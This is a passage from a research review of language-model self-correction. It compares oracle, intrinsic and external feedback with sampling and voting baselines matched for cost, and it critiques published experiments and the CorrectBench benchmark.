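Kang and colleagues then asked what models learn from reasoning that contains many such passages. They fine-tuned two models on solutions cut off after the first, second and so on up to the sixth candidate, with the same number of training tokens each time. Models trained on the longest solutions scored about four points higher than those trained on the shortest. Nearly all of the gain came from better first candidates, and only 0.3 points came from later corrections. However, they had selected solutions in which the right answer appeared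 more than six times, so the examples probably contained a lot of confirmation and very little correction, which gave the models little chance to learn correction.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Recovery*, built training data that does contain failures. They cut a model's failed solutions off halfway, had it continue five times from that point, and kept the continuations that reached the right answer. They fine-tuned the model to produce only the continuation, so it did not learn to reproduce the failed beginning. Fine-tuning on 6,000 such examples raised a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 30.0% to 37.5%, compared with 34.7% after fine-tuning on the same number of ordinary correct solutions.

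Training on the recovery data also gave better results on every other benchmark in the main comparison, at two model sizes, though often by less than a point. The model may plausibly have learned to recover, but the two datasets may also differ in difficulty, because a failed beginning can only come from a problem that the model sometimes gets wrong. Some of those beginnings may not contain a mistake. The paper calls the method self-supervised, but the training note should say that the examples were selected using an answer key.

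*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) trains a model to write reasoning chains with labelled solution steps, error-detection steps and fixed steps. The labels make corrections easier to find, but the model then corrects a step instead of an answer.

Planting errors in a model's reasoning gives a more controlled test. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly, made one step of its reasoning wrong, deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. Gemma-2-9B then reached a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU, which tests knowledge of many subjects, and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. A DeepSeek model trained for reasoning carried errors forward less often. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a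 similar test, with a false sum at the start of the reasoning.

On GSM8K, Gemma explicitly corrected the planted error in only 1.6% of cases. In 94.5%, it continued with correct reasoning without mentioning the error, so counting phrases such as "wait" would miss most of the recoveries. A judge model could not reliably separate silent from explicit recoveries either, as the share it labelled silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% depending on the wording of its instructions. Final-answer accuracy is the safer measure, though these tests cover only questions that the model could already answer.

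### Critics from other models

A separate critic adds knowledge from its own training. The form of its feedback determines how much of that knowledge can reach the revision.

In *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B to estimate the probability that each step of a solution leads to the right answer. When a step's probability falls below a threshold, their system, StepCo, gives GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o that step and its probability as the only feedback, and the larger model rewrites the solution from that step.

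On GSM8K with GPT-3.5, StepCo repaired 13.7% of all answers and broke 5.3%, while prompting GPT-3.5 to correct itself repaired 9.5% and broke 14.5%. Applied to the reported 78.6% for GPT-3.5 with step-by-step reasoning, these changes give the published final scores of 87.0% and 73.6%. They imply that the critic raised recovery (the share of wrong answers repaired) from 44% to 64% and retention (the share of right answers kept) from 82% to 93%. A change in prompt usually improves one at the expense of the other, so improving both is good evidence that the critic could distinguish right steps from wrong ones.

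Wu and colleagues trained the critic with labels derived from known answers. For each step of a solution, they generated many continuations and recorded the share that ended correctly. At inference, the critic receives only the question and the solution, so the loop has no oracle.

A model that knows where its error is may still fail to correct it. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) analyses 15,200 reasoning traces from four open models and concludes that the models fail mainly because they do not notice their errors. It recommends leaving detection to an external monitor that inserts a statement of uncertainty into the reasoning. But the models solved fewer than 40% of problems even when they knew where the error was, so repair also seems to have been a serious obstacle.

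A critic that writes prose can give the model more than the location of an error, including the answer itself. Saunders and colleagues used several artificial tasks alongside summarization, and the critiques for these tasks reveal different amounts of the answer. For a satisfiability problem, the critique names a clause that the proposed values do not satisfy, but the model still has to find better values. For an addition problem, the critique gives the correct value of a wrong digit. For reading questions, one example critique is "Answer to question 2 should be A", which a model could follow without understanding the passage.

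This matters most when the critic is stronger than the model it corrects. Suppose a small model gets 50% of a set of questions right and a large one would get 90%. If the large model puts its own answers into its critiques and the small one copies them, accuracy rises by 40 points, but this gain measures the large model's ability to answer. A critique that supplies only a missing intermediate result can have nearly the same effect if the remaining steps are routine arithmetic.

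Experimenters can check for this by reporting how well the critic answers the questions on its own. If the revised answers are no better than the critic's, a user should ask the critic directly. Experimenters can also remove answers and corrected values from the critiques and run the revision again. StepCo has less of this problem because its critic is a small model that returns a probability, which doesn't contain an answer.

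### Real users and simulated ones

A person's remark can, for example, add a requirement ("make it shorter"), supply a fact ("she was born in Chicago") or report a test result ("the program crashes on an empty list"). Anyone who has read the story could make the remark about the video game. None of these people needs an answer key, so their feedback is realistic, and the note should say what the person knew. A teacher who has the solution can give the same information as an oracle, but such feedback is still realistic in a classroom.

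The question "Are you sure?" adds no facts, but it may still carry information if users ask it more often after wrong answers. If an experimenter uses the answer key to ask it only after wrong answers, the question is oracle feedback.

Simulated users often know far more than real ones. *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow corrections better when a user edits the faulty passage directly instead of sending a message about it. On most of the benchmarks, GPT-5-mini simulated an expert user. It was given the correct answer, pointed out the earliest serious error and suggested a fix. A further step removed the final answer from the critique if it appeared there.

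For logic puzzles, a solver program supplied the feedback, such as "the name of House 1 is Eric, not Alice". It gave up to four of these corrections per round, so ten rounds could reveal up to 40 values of the solution.

On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Qwen2.5-7B started at 10.3%. After nine rounds, it reached 46.0% with ordinary messages and 69.1% with direct edits. These scores are cumulative, so they presumably count a question as solved once any round produces the right answer. Comparing the two kinds of feedback is informative because both came from the same simulated expert. However, the rise from 10.3% is an oracle result even if the final answer is removed from the critiques, because the expert used that answer to find the error and choose the fix.

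Choi and colleagues also tried weaker feedback, indicating only that the name of House 1 "is not Alice". A simulated user still needs the solution to give this feedback. Direct editing again did better than messages.

Their study with real people avoids this problem. Domain experts revised model-written summaries and reported more satisfaction and much less fatigue when they could edit the text directly. They gave the highest ratings to a mixture of edits and messages. These ratings are better evidence about ordinary use than the benchmark scores are, but they do not measure how many errors the experts missed or introduced. A simulated user could come closer to these conditions if it had only the source text and sometimes made mistakes, as real readers do.

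## Matching the cost: correction against sampling and voting

One round of critique and revision takes three model calls, one each for the answer, the critique and the new answer. Comparing the revised answer with the model's first answer therefore compares three calls with one, or five with one after two rounds. Extra calls can raise accuracy without any critique, so even a gain over a well-prompted first answer doesn't show that correction was the best use of those calls. Whether it was is part of Kamoi and colleagues' comparison question, and Huang and colleagues argue that answering it requires baselines that use the same amount of inference compute.

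### Other uses for the extra calls

Self-consistency, the vote among independent answers, needs no verifier, but it needs answers that can match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice options. It also needs the right answer to be the model's most frequent one. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. A vote among three samples is then right 64.8% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right 35.2% of the time, which is worse than a single sample.

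Generate-and-rank, often called best-of-N, samples N answers, scores them with a verifier and keeps the best. The verifier can be the model itself, a separately trained scorer or a set of tests.

For code, researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes the tests. If each sample has the same independent chance p of passing, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 40% and three samples, pass@3 is 78.4%, far above the 35.2% for voting, because the tests can identify a correct program even when most of the samples are wrong. A user who has the tests can achieve this score. If the tests are available only for scoring the benchmark, pass@k is an upper limit, like the any-correct scores in oracle experiments.

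A correction loop must be compared with a baseline that uses the same source of feedback. If the loop stops when an answer matches the answer key, the baseline should be the any-correct score, which is the share of problems where at least one of the same number of samples is correct. A loop that runs visible tests should be compared with samples filtered by those tests, and an intrinsic loop with voting or the model's own ranking of its samples.

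### Debate against voting

Huang and colleagues repeated a published experiment on multi-agent debate, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 read each other's answers before answering again. They kept the original prompts but used all 1,319 GSM8K test questions instead of 100. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time.

| Responses | Debate | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% (one round) | 85.3% |
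| 9 | 83.0% (two rounds) | 88.2% |

The original study compared debate with a vote over only three responses, one for each debating agent. In that comparison, two rounds of debate score half a point higher. When both methods use nine responses, voting leads by 5.2 points, or about 69 questions. Huang and colleagues regard debate as another way of reaching consistency, in which the models agree on an answer instead of having it chosen by a vote count. Once the agents have read each other's answers, their responses are no longer independent, so a mistake can spread among them.

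Comparing debate and voting at equal numbers of responses also favours debate, because only the debating agents read each other's answers. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) analyses this extra reading and concludes that self-consistency does at least as well as debate. In its experiments, however, debating groups beat a single agent with a long chain of reasoning when both generated the same number of tokens.

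### Repairing code or writing it again

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) counted each repair as an additional sample. A model wrote several programs and ran them on the tests. If none passed, it explained what was wrong with each one and wrote repaired versions. Ten initial programs with one repair each count as 20 samples, so the baseline was pass@20 from the same model. Both methods had the full set of tests.

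For GPT-4 on APPS, a collection of interview and competition problems, this arrangement gave 1.05 times the baseline pass rate. Starting from two programs and repairing each ten times gave 0.97 times the baseline for 22 samples. Olausson and colleagues found the same pattern throughout. Repairs of one program all keep its approach, so a varied set of first programs is more likely to include one that is nearly right.

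With the best settings, repair beat fresh samples by up to 8% for GPT-4 on APPS. On HumanEval, the gains were up to 10% for Code Llama, a 13-billion-parameter open model, and up to 3% for GPT-3.5. These are relative gains from the best of many settings, so a user who has to choose a setting in advance should expect smaller gains. Gains were also hard to predict, because an easier problem makes both repairs and fresh samples more likely to succeed.

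Better feedback made a much larger difference. The table shows the percentage of repaired programs that passed.

| Model writing the repairs | Problems | Own feedback | Better feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama | HumanEval | 9.1% | 20.1% (from GPT-3.5) |
| Code Llama | HumanEval | 9.1% | 39.3% (from GPT-4) |
| GPT-3.5 | APPS | 4.7% | 11.5% (from GPT-4) |
| GPT-4 | 40 failed APPS programs | 33.3% | 52.6% (from people) |

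At every budget, the weaker models did better when they repaired their answers with a stronger model's feedback than when they drew fresh samples. This supports Olausson and colleagues' view that poor diagnosis of errors limits self-repair, but the combination isn't necessarily good value, because a call to GPT-4 costs more than a call to Code Llama.

The human feedback came from 16 people, nearly all graduate students. About 9% of their explanations were obviously inaccurate, compared with 40% of GPT-4's. They had the advantage of being able to search online and of starting with two of GPT-4's explanations. Olausson and colleagues did not record how long they took, so the cost of their help cannot be compared with the cost of more samples.

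*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) later tested whether the feedback helps at all by giving small models a placebo, a notice that the program had failed with no details. Real test output did not work measurably better than the placebo. Sampling again without showing the model its failed program worked best below 7 billion parameters and tied with the best alternative at 7 billion. It also used 2.5 to 5.5 times fewer tokens. Models that saw their earlier program wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when they started afresh.

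Larger and newer models seem to make better use of a failed program. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, tested models from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that repair becomes more favourable relative to resampling as models become more capable. Li, Fazzini and colleagues (2026), in *CUDABeaver*, gave frontier models five calls to fix faulty GPU programs, either in sequence with feedback or as five separate attempts. Switching between the two changed pass rates by up to 9.9 points and reordered the models more than any other change to the test. Although both methods used five calls, they did not use the same number of tokens, because the sequential prompts included up to four earlier attempts and their error messages.

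### Calls, tokens and money

A calculation shows how much the unit matters. Suppose a question takes 200 tokens, an answer 500 and a critique 300. Each call in the correction loop rereads everything so far, while each independent sample reads only the question. In the last row, writing a token costs five times as much as reading one, and the figures are multiples of the price of reading one token.

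| Unit | One sample | One round of correction | Equivalent samples | Two rounds | Equivalent samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 1 | 3 | 3.0 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Tokens written | 500 | 1,300 | 2.6 | 2,100 | 4.2 |
| Tokens read and written | 700 | 3,200 | 4.6 | 7,300 | 10.4 |
| Price | 2,700 | 8,400 | 3.1 | 15,700 | 5.8 |

Suppose that two rounds of correction reach 79% accuracy, while voting reaches 77% with four samples, 78% with five and 81% with ten. Correction is more accurate than voting if the experimenters match calls, written tokens or price, but less accurate if they match all tokens. Matching waiting time would also favour voting, because samples can run in parallel while each revision has to wait for the previous step.

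*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) measured how many tokens each of seven methods generated and compared each method with voting at the same token count. The tests used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Self-Refine ran for three rounds, which took seven model calls.

| Model | Benchmark | Single answer | Self-Refine | Voting at the same cost |
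|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | GSM8K | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% |
| 1.5B | MATH-500 | 47.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| 3B | GSM8K | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.1% |
| 3B | MATH-500 | 61.3% | 58.7% | 63.7% |
| 7B | GSM8K | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% |
| 7B | MATH-500 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% |

In five of the six rows, Self-Refine scored the same as a single answer while writing about five or six times as many tokens. It looks harmless when compared only with the first answer, but a comparison with voting shows what the same number of tokens could have achieved. Across all seven methods, voting did significantly better in ten of the 36 comparisons and significantly worse in none, where significance is statistical.

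These results agree with *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024), which compared seven reasoning strategies by queries and tokens and found the models of the time mostly incapable of evaluating their own answers. Mirzaei tested this ability separately by drawing eight samples and either asking the model to pick the best one or taking a vote. On MATH-500, the 3B model scored 52.0% when it picked and 69.3% with voting. For the 7B model, voting led by only 1.3 to 2.0 points, which could be chance. Self-Refine still trailed voting significantly at that size, so models may learn to choose between answers before they learn to rewrite them.

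Counting input toward the cost made the comparison worse for the model's own choice, because the model had to reread all eight solutions. On MATH-500, the 3B model's deficit against voting at equal cost grew from 14.1 to 16.8 points. Mirzaei could not do the same calculation for Self-Refine because the intermediate prompts were not stored, but Self-Refine's repeated reading would push the result in the same direction.

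### Reasoning models: conflicting results

Results from small models without reasoning training may not hold for models that think at length before answering. In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3, distilled DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 models on AIME 2025 and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. On both, sampling up to eight independent solutions did better than generating up to eight in sequence.

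On code, Gu and colleagues initially gave the independent samples an advantage by selecting among them with extra tests that the sequential loop did not have. When they applied the same selection to the sequential solutions, the gap narrowed but did not close. Long prompts were not the main problem either, since Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy was 63.2% with 32,000 tokens of unrelated code added and 62.2% without them.

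The models explored less when earlier solutions were in view. They reasoned for less time and produced more similar answers. Qwen3-14B gave the answer 147 twice in a row, with nearly the same argument, to a problem whose correct answer is 735. Eight revisions therefore involved less reasoning than eight independent samples, so matching by the number of solutions gave revision a smaller token budget. More rounds could make up the difference in tokens, but they would do little for a model that keeps repeating itself.

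Sharma and Chopra (2025) reported nearly the opposite in *The Sequential Edge*. They gave five open models three, six or nine attempts at AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), with up to 4,096 tokens per attempt. Sequential attempts beat parallel ones in 43 of 45 comparisons. The largest gap was for Qwen3-235B on AIME 2025, where six sequential attempts scored 76.7% and six parallel ones scored 30.0%.

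The token limit is the most likely reason for the disagreement. A hard competition problem can take more than 4,096 tokens to solve. A parallel attempt that reaches the limit may have no answer to add to the vote, while the next sequential attempt can continue the unfinished reasoning. Much of the gain could therefore come from longer reasoning rather than from correcting mistakes. The gaps on GPQA-Diamond were mostly under five points, which fits this explanation if those questions take fewer tokens to solve.

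Some of the paper's figures also conflict. Its main table gives GPT-OSS-120B 66.7% for six sequential attempts at AIME 2024, but its comparison of voting methods lists a best score of 56.7% for the same setup, which only equals the parallel result. A rerun with a higher token limit per attempt would be more useful than further comparisons at 4,096 tokens.

*Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (Rance, Pizzati and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that revision stalls because it explores too little. Across 27 combinations of method, model and benchmark, 53.8% of runs settled within four steps into a set of answers they were unlikely to leave. Switching at random between three models helped runs leave these sets. With this switching, revision found correct answers to more of the problems than parallel sampling did, by 3.3 percentage points.

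That figure counts a problem as solved if any answer along the way was correct, as in the UK AI Security Institute's study of repeated submissions. Mixing models also made the loop discard more correct answers. A version that balanced mixing models with using only the strongest one raised final accuracy by 2.2 to 2.3 points on two benchmarks, but that gain is over the same loop with one model, not over voting.

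A correction loop that stops early can save a lot of computation. *CoRefine* (2026), which uses a model's confidence to guide refinement, reports using 62 to 286 times fewer tokens than voting over 512 samples, with higher accuracy in six of eight configurations. The comparison overstates the savings, because voting gains little from its last few hundred samples and a much smaller vote might have scored as well as one over 512. The accuracy gains of 13 to 17 points on HMMT25, a mathematics competition, are more persuasive, because a smaller vote is unlikely to have closed a gap of that size.

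### What the same money buys

In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted the dollar cost of every call, including those for critiques and selection. They tested five inexpensive reasoning models and used a single answer from Claude Opus 5.5 as a stronger reference. The table shows the results for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at its peak price, on 60 competition mathematics problems.

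| Method | Problems solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 46 | $0.051 |
| Critique and revision | 48 | $0.096 |
| Two answers, vote | 47 | $0.098 |
| Three answers, vote | 50 | $0.144 |
| Three answers, model picks one | 52 | $0.176 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one answer | 57 | $0.103 |

Revision cost less than three full answers because the loop ended whenever the critique approved the first one. It solved one more problem than the two-answer vote for about the same money. But a two-answer vote is the weakest kind, because the first answer stands whenever the two disagree. Also, one of revision's two gains came from replacing an empty response. The stronger model, Opus, solved nine more problems than revision for less than a cent more per problem. DeepSeek's off-peak price is about half as much, and at that price all of the cheaper model's methods cost less than Opus. They could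 still suit a user who accepts lower accuracy.

The programming results show how much can depend on the final selection. The five models each wrote three programs for each of 100 problems. When each model chose among its own programs, 376 of the 500 submissions were correct. Choosing the program that passed the most public examples raised this to 453, at lower cost. Most of the difference arose because the models often failed to return a usable choice. Keeping the first available program in those cases raised the models' own total to 437. A detail like this could reverse the result of a comparison between correction and sampling, so experimenters should report failed outputs separately from wrong choices.

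Sampling is harder to use as a baseline for agents because their actions can change their surroundings. An agent that has sent an email cannot discard that attempt and sample another. Yang and colleagues had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash review its own progress every two steps while it carried out tasks in simulated apps. With these reviews, it completed 55 of 160 tasks, down from 78, and the average cost rose from $0.020 to $0.030.

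## Using the classification to compare published results

A reported gain can depend on an answer key, an instruction missing from the first prompt, a late web search or simply more model calls. One headline figure may combine several of these. The following steps, taken in order, separate them:

1. List everything the revision step sees: the question, the draft, any critique, search results, program output and the instructions. If another model or a person wrote the critique, list what that critic saw too.
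2. Find each use of the ground truth. Apart from final scoring, it may have decided which answers to revise, when to stop, what the feedback said or which of several attempts counted.
3. Ask whether the first answer could have used the same instructions and information. This usually means reading the two prompts side by side.
4. Count the cost in calls, tokens or money, and look for a baseline that spent as much.
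5. State the claim that the experiment supports.

The abstract rarely gives enough detail to identify the source of feedback. Huang and colleagues complain that some papers put crucial details about their use of labels in less prominent sections, so the appendix and the printed prompts are often the best places to start.

### An invented paper

Suppose a paper reports that a review-and-revise method raised accuracy on 1,000 physics problems from 70% to 82%. The abstract states that the model can correct its own mistakes.

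The revision prompt contains the question, the draft and a critique by the same model. So far, the 12-point gain appears to come from intrinsic self-correction.

According to the appendix, the program had the model revise an answer only if it didn't match the key. The model therefore revised 300 wrong answers, corrected 120 of them and could not make a right answer wrong. The 82% means only that at least one of two attempts was right on 820 problems. In a run without the key, reported in another table, the model made the same 120 corrections but also changed 50 of its 700 right answers to wrong ones, which brought its final score to 77%.

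The critique prompt also includes an instruction to round answers to a whole number, which the first prompt lacks. Some of the original answers marked wrong were therefore correct but had decimals. With the rounding instruction added to the first prompt, the first answers score 75%. Revision without the answer key then corrects 60 wrong answers and makes 30 correct ones wrong, for a final score of 78%.

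Finally, each correction takes three calls. A vote among three first answers, all written with the better prompt, scores 79%.

| Fact uncovered | Figures that now matter | Supported claim |
|---|---|---|
| The model reviews its own draft | 70 → 82 | The model corrects itself unaided |
| The key selects the answers to revise | 70 → 77 without the key | The unaided gain is 7 points, and 82% is an upper limit |
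| Only the critique prompt has the rounding rule | 75 → 78 | Revision adds 3 points to a properly instructed first answer |
| Revision takes three calls | 78 against 79 for voting | Revision has no advantage over a vote of the same size |

The three-point gain from revision is probably real, since correcting 60 wrong answers while spoiling only 30 right ones would be unlikely by chance. The vote's ten-question lead over revision could easily be luck. These results give no reason to choose revision over the vote, but the gain is still relevant to research on whether models can notice errors.

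Few real papers include all these reruns. If this one had disclosed the stopping rule but not reported a run without it, a reader could conclude only that 82% is an upper limit, not that the model cannot correct itself.

### Nine published experiments

The table applies the same steps to experiments rather than papers. Four of its rows come from one paper and three from another.

| Experiment | Source of feedback | Use of ground truth | Parity of first answer | Cost match | Supported claim |
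|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues: GPT-3.5 on GSM8K with labels, 75.9 → 84.3 | Oracle | Stopping and scoring | Yes | No | Upper limit for two rounds of this revision |
| Huang and colleagues: GPT-4 Turbo on GSM8K, 91.5 → 90.0 | Intrinsic | Scoring | Yes | Not needed, since a single answer did better | These prompts brought no gain |
| Huang and colleagues: Self-Refine's constrained generation, rerun with its own prompts, 53.0 → 61.1 | Intrinsic, plus a new requirement | None | No | No | Revision helps if the first prompt omits the requirement |
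| Huang and colleagues: debate with nine responses, 83.0 against 88.2 for voting | Intrinsic, between copies of one model | Scoring | Yes | Yes, by responses | Voting is better at this budget |
| Igitkhanian and Arakelyan: hints by small models, average gain 4.4 | Oracle | Choosing questions, writing hints, scoring | Does not affect the claim | No | Small models diagnose errors poorly even with the answer |
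| Stav and colleagues: Claude Haiku 4.5 on satisfiability, 75.6 → 93.6 | Intrinsic | Scoring | Partial, since only the revision prompt asks for a check of each clause | No | Checking repairs answers, perhaps without needing a second round |
| Gou and colleagues: ChatGPT on AmbigNQ, first answer from memory, 51.8 → 62.0 | External knowledge | Scoring | No | Ten-answer vote without search, 52.6 | The whole system beats answering from memory |
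| Gou and colleagues: ChatGPT on AmbigNQ, first answer after a search, 52.0 → 60.4 | External knowledge | Scoring | Yes | No | Correction can improve an answer that already used search |
| Gou and colleagues: ChatGPT on GSM8K with an interpreter, 72.5 → 78.2 | External tool | Scoring | Yes, since the first program also ran | No | The loop helps, but the interpreter adds only 1.2 points |

The vote in the AmbigNQ row had no access to search, so the comparison is unequal. Gou and colleagues also ran their loop, CRITIC, without search, which allows a better comparison. Across three question-answering benchmarks and two OpenAI models, CRITIC without search beat the ten-answer vote once, tied twice and lost three times. With search, CRITIC won five of the six comparisons. Its advantage over voting therefore seems to come from the web pages.

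The closest baseline for CRITIC's oracle runs is rejection sampling, which presumably used the answer key to pick a correct answer from fresh samples. With ChatGPT, these runs scored 69.6% against 60.9% for rejection sampling on AmbigNQ, 44.3% against 42.0% on HotpotQA, and 80.9% against 82.0% on TriviaQA. Their gains over a single answer were much larger, at 17.8, 11.6 and 8.0 points respectively.

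### Disagreements that disappear and one that remains

Sorting the experiments resolves several apparent contradictions. In each case below, both results can be right because the experiments tested different things. RCI raised GSM8K scores when it used the answer key and lowered them when it didn't. Self-Refine improved constrained generation when the first prompt was vague but made it worse when that prompt was clear. RARR slightly improved biographies written from memory but damaged those written after a search. Debate beat a vote among three answers but lost to a vote among nine.

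The drops in score reported in 2023 and the gains reported in 2026 are harder to reconcile, since both come from intrinsic self-correction. Huang and colleagues found no gain in any of their ten combinations of model and benchmark. Stav and colleagues report that revision significantly improved scores on every benchmark they used, when results were pooled over five models. The two papers share no model or benchmark, so we can't tell from them whether better models or more suitable tasks made the difference.

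Starting accuracy could explain part of the difference between these results. On the open-answer questions of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, DeepSeek V3.1 corrected 21.8% of its wrong answers and broke 6.8% of its right ones, which raised its accuracy from 35.3% to 47.0%. For a model that started at GPT-4's 95.5% on GSM8K, the same rates would lower accuracy by 5.5 points. GPT-4 lost 4.0 points after one round of self-correction. The same rates could therefore have produced both a large gain in 2026 and a fall in 2023.

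Starting accuracy cannot be the whole explanation. Claude Haiku 4.5 on satisfiability and GPT-3.5 on GSM8K both started near 76%, yet one round of revision raised Haiku's score by 18 points and slightly lowered GPT-3.5's. The two runs differ in task, model and revision prompt, any of which could be responsible.

Zhang at least keeps one of the 2023 benchmarks, GSM8K, on which most of the newer open models did not lose accuracy. But the result depends heavily on how a program chooses the final answer. In some runs, the model had to write either KEEP or CHANGE, and the program applied that decision. Under this rule, Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy went from 37.9% to 37.1%. When Zhang instead scored whatever answer could be extracted from the second response, the model's accuracy was 0.0%. OLMo-3.1-32B went from 47.5% to 48.6% by the first method and to 26.8% by the second. Zhang regards these gaps as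 signs of formatting trouble rather than bad reasoning, but they are larger than most of the effects debated in self-correction papers.

A direct test would be fairly easy, since Llama 2 70B is an open model that researchers can still run. They could evaluate it and Claude Haiku on both the satisfiability problems and GSM8K, using the same prompts and method of extracting answers.

### CorrectBench

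Comparisons across papers would be easier if one team ran many methods on the same questions. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* attempts this with a benchmark called CorrectBench, which sorts methods into three groups:

- Intrinsic: RCI, CoVe, Self-Refine and Reflexion without tools.
- External: Reflexion with tools, RARR, CRITIC and RATT, which revises drafts against retrieved web text.
- Fine-tuned: DCoT, which trains a model to compare several chains of reasoning; SCORE, which trains small models to correct themselves and is unrelated to Google's SCoRe; and SuperCorrect, which trains on corrected errors.

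The tasks cover commonsense reasoning and knowledge (HotpotQA, CommonSenseQA and GPQA), mathematics (GSM8K, AQUA and MATH) and code (HumanEval), with about 100 questions from each dataset. Nine models took part in the main comparison: two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, QWQ-32B and DeepSeek-V3. These are their average scores:

| Method | HotpotQA | CommonSenseQA | GPQA | GSM8K | AQUA | MATH | HumanEval |
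|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 80.8 | 80.0 | 18.6 | 86.5 | 61.2 | 75.1 | 72.7 |
| Chain of thought | 83.3 | 78.0 | 16.5 | 92.0 | 60.2 | 72.6 | 60.1 |
| RCI | 79.7 | 76.3 | 20.0 | 87.0 | 67.1 | 74.9 | 67.5 |
| CoVe | 83.0 | 78.5 | 37.4 | 92.2 | 71.1 | 79.3 | 77.0 |
| Self-Refine | 85.5 | 81.1 | 40.7 | 91.7 | 69.5 | 81.8 | – |
| Reflexion, no tools | 69.5 | 63.9 | 19.3 | 67.6 | 48.3 | 65.0 | – |
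| Reflexion, tools | 88.0 | 82.2 | 26.9 | 89.9 | 68.2 | 81.4 | – |
| RARR | 85.5 | 80.6 | 36.8 | 88.9 | 66.8 | 82.8 | 77.4 |
| RATT | 79.6 | 80.8 | 25.9 | 88.1 | 68.1 | 80.7 | 73.4 |
| CRITIC | – | 81.8 | – | 77.5 | – | – | – |

In the chain-of-thought baseline, the model answers once, following an instruction to reason step by step. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* calls this baseline competitive, which is true on GSM8K, where it scored within a point of the best method, and roughly true on HotpotQA. On the other five datasets, it did worse than the plain prompt.

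The paper also concludes that self-correction helps most on complex tasks, especially GPQA. GPQA normally offers four options, so random guessing would score 25%, but the plain prompt averaged 18.6%. Qwen2.5-72B, a strong model for its time, scored 9.9%. Either the experimenters changed the format or the grader could not read many of the answers. If the grader was the problem, a second response may have gained 20 points mainly by stating its answer more clearly.

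CoVe's average gain of 4.3 points on HumanEval also comes almost entirely from one model, QWQ-32B, which rose from 19.9% to 56.7%. Without it, the average gain is 0.2 points. The CRITIC figure for GSM8K looks like a mistake, because the main table reports a loss of nine points but the results for the nine individual models average to almost no change.

For the fine-tuned methods, the comparison breaks down completely:

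| Method and model | CommonSenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 31.4 | 56.8 |
| DCoT, Llama 2 7B | 29.7 | 41.2 |
| SCORE, Gemma 7B | 43.3 | 75.3 |
| SCORE, Llama 2 13B | 41.5 | 72.1 |
| SuperCorrect, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 46.3 | 84.3 |

Four different models share a single baseline, which cannot be the starting score of all of them. SuperCorrect uses a model specialised in mathematics, so its apparent gain of 27.6 points on GSM8K includes any advantage that model already had. The same problem affects its apparent gains on MATH (from 41.7% to 70.2%) and HumanEval (from 26.3% to 39.3%).

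A separate test on 150 MATH problems measured cost:

| Method | Tokens | Calls | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 791 | 1.0 | 68.5% |
| Chain of thought | 1,804 | 1.0 | 69.5% |
| RCI | 1,780 | 1.2 | 70.2% |
| CoVe | 2,019 | 1.0 | 75.0% |
| Reflexion, no tools | 1,460 | 3.5 | 72.8% |
| Reflexion, tools | 1,712 | 4.0 | 74.5% |
| RARR | 533 | 2.0 | 76.3% |
| RATT | 2,185 | 3.0 | 78.7% |

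Correction methods also took longer to respond than the two single-answer baselines on the three models timed, and RATT was especially slow. DeepSeek-V3 was notably slower than Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o. Feeding the output of one method into another raised accuracy further on GPQA and MATH but required even more computation.

The paper's third conclusion is that reasoning models gain little because they already correct themselves. The evidence for this comes mostly from DeepSeek-V3. But QWQ-32B, the other model the paper classes as a reasoning model in the main comparison, gained 30.2 points on GSM8K with CoVe.

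### The procedure applied to CorrectBench

Reflexion appears in two groups, with the version without tools classed as intrinsic. But its printed reflection prompt includes "You were unsuccessful in answering the question", and the sample transcript contains "Answer is CORRECT", so something in the loop was grading the answers. If the grades came from the answer key, as they did in the original Reflexion experiment on HotpotQA, both versions belong under oracle feedback.

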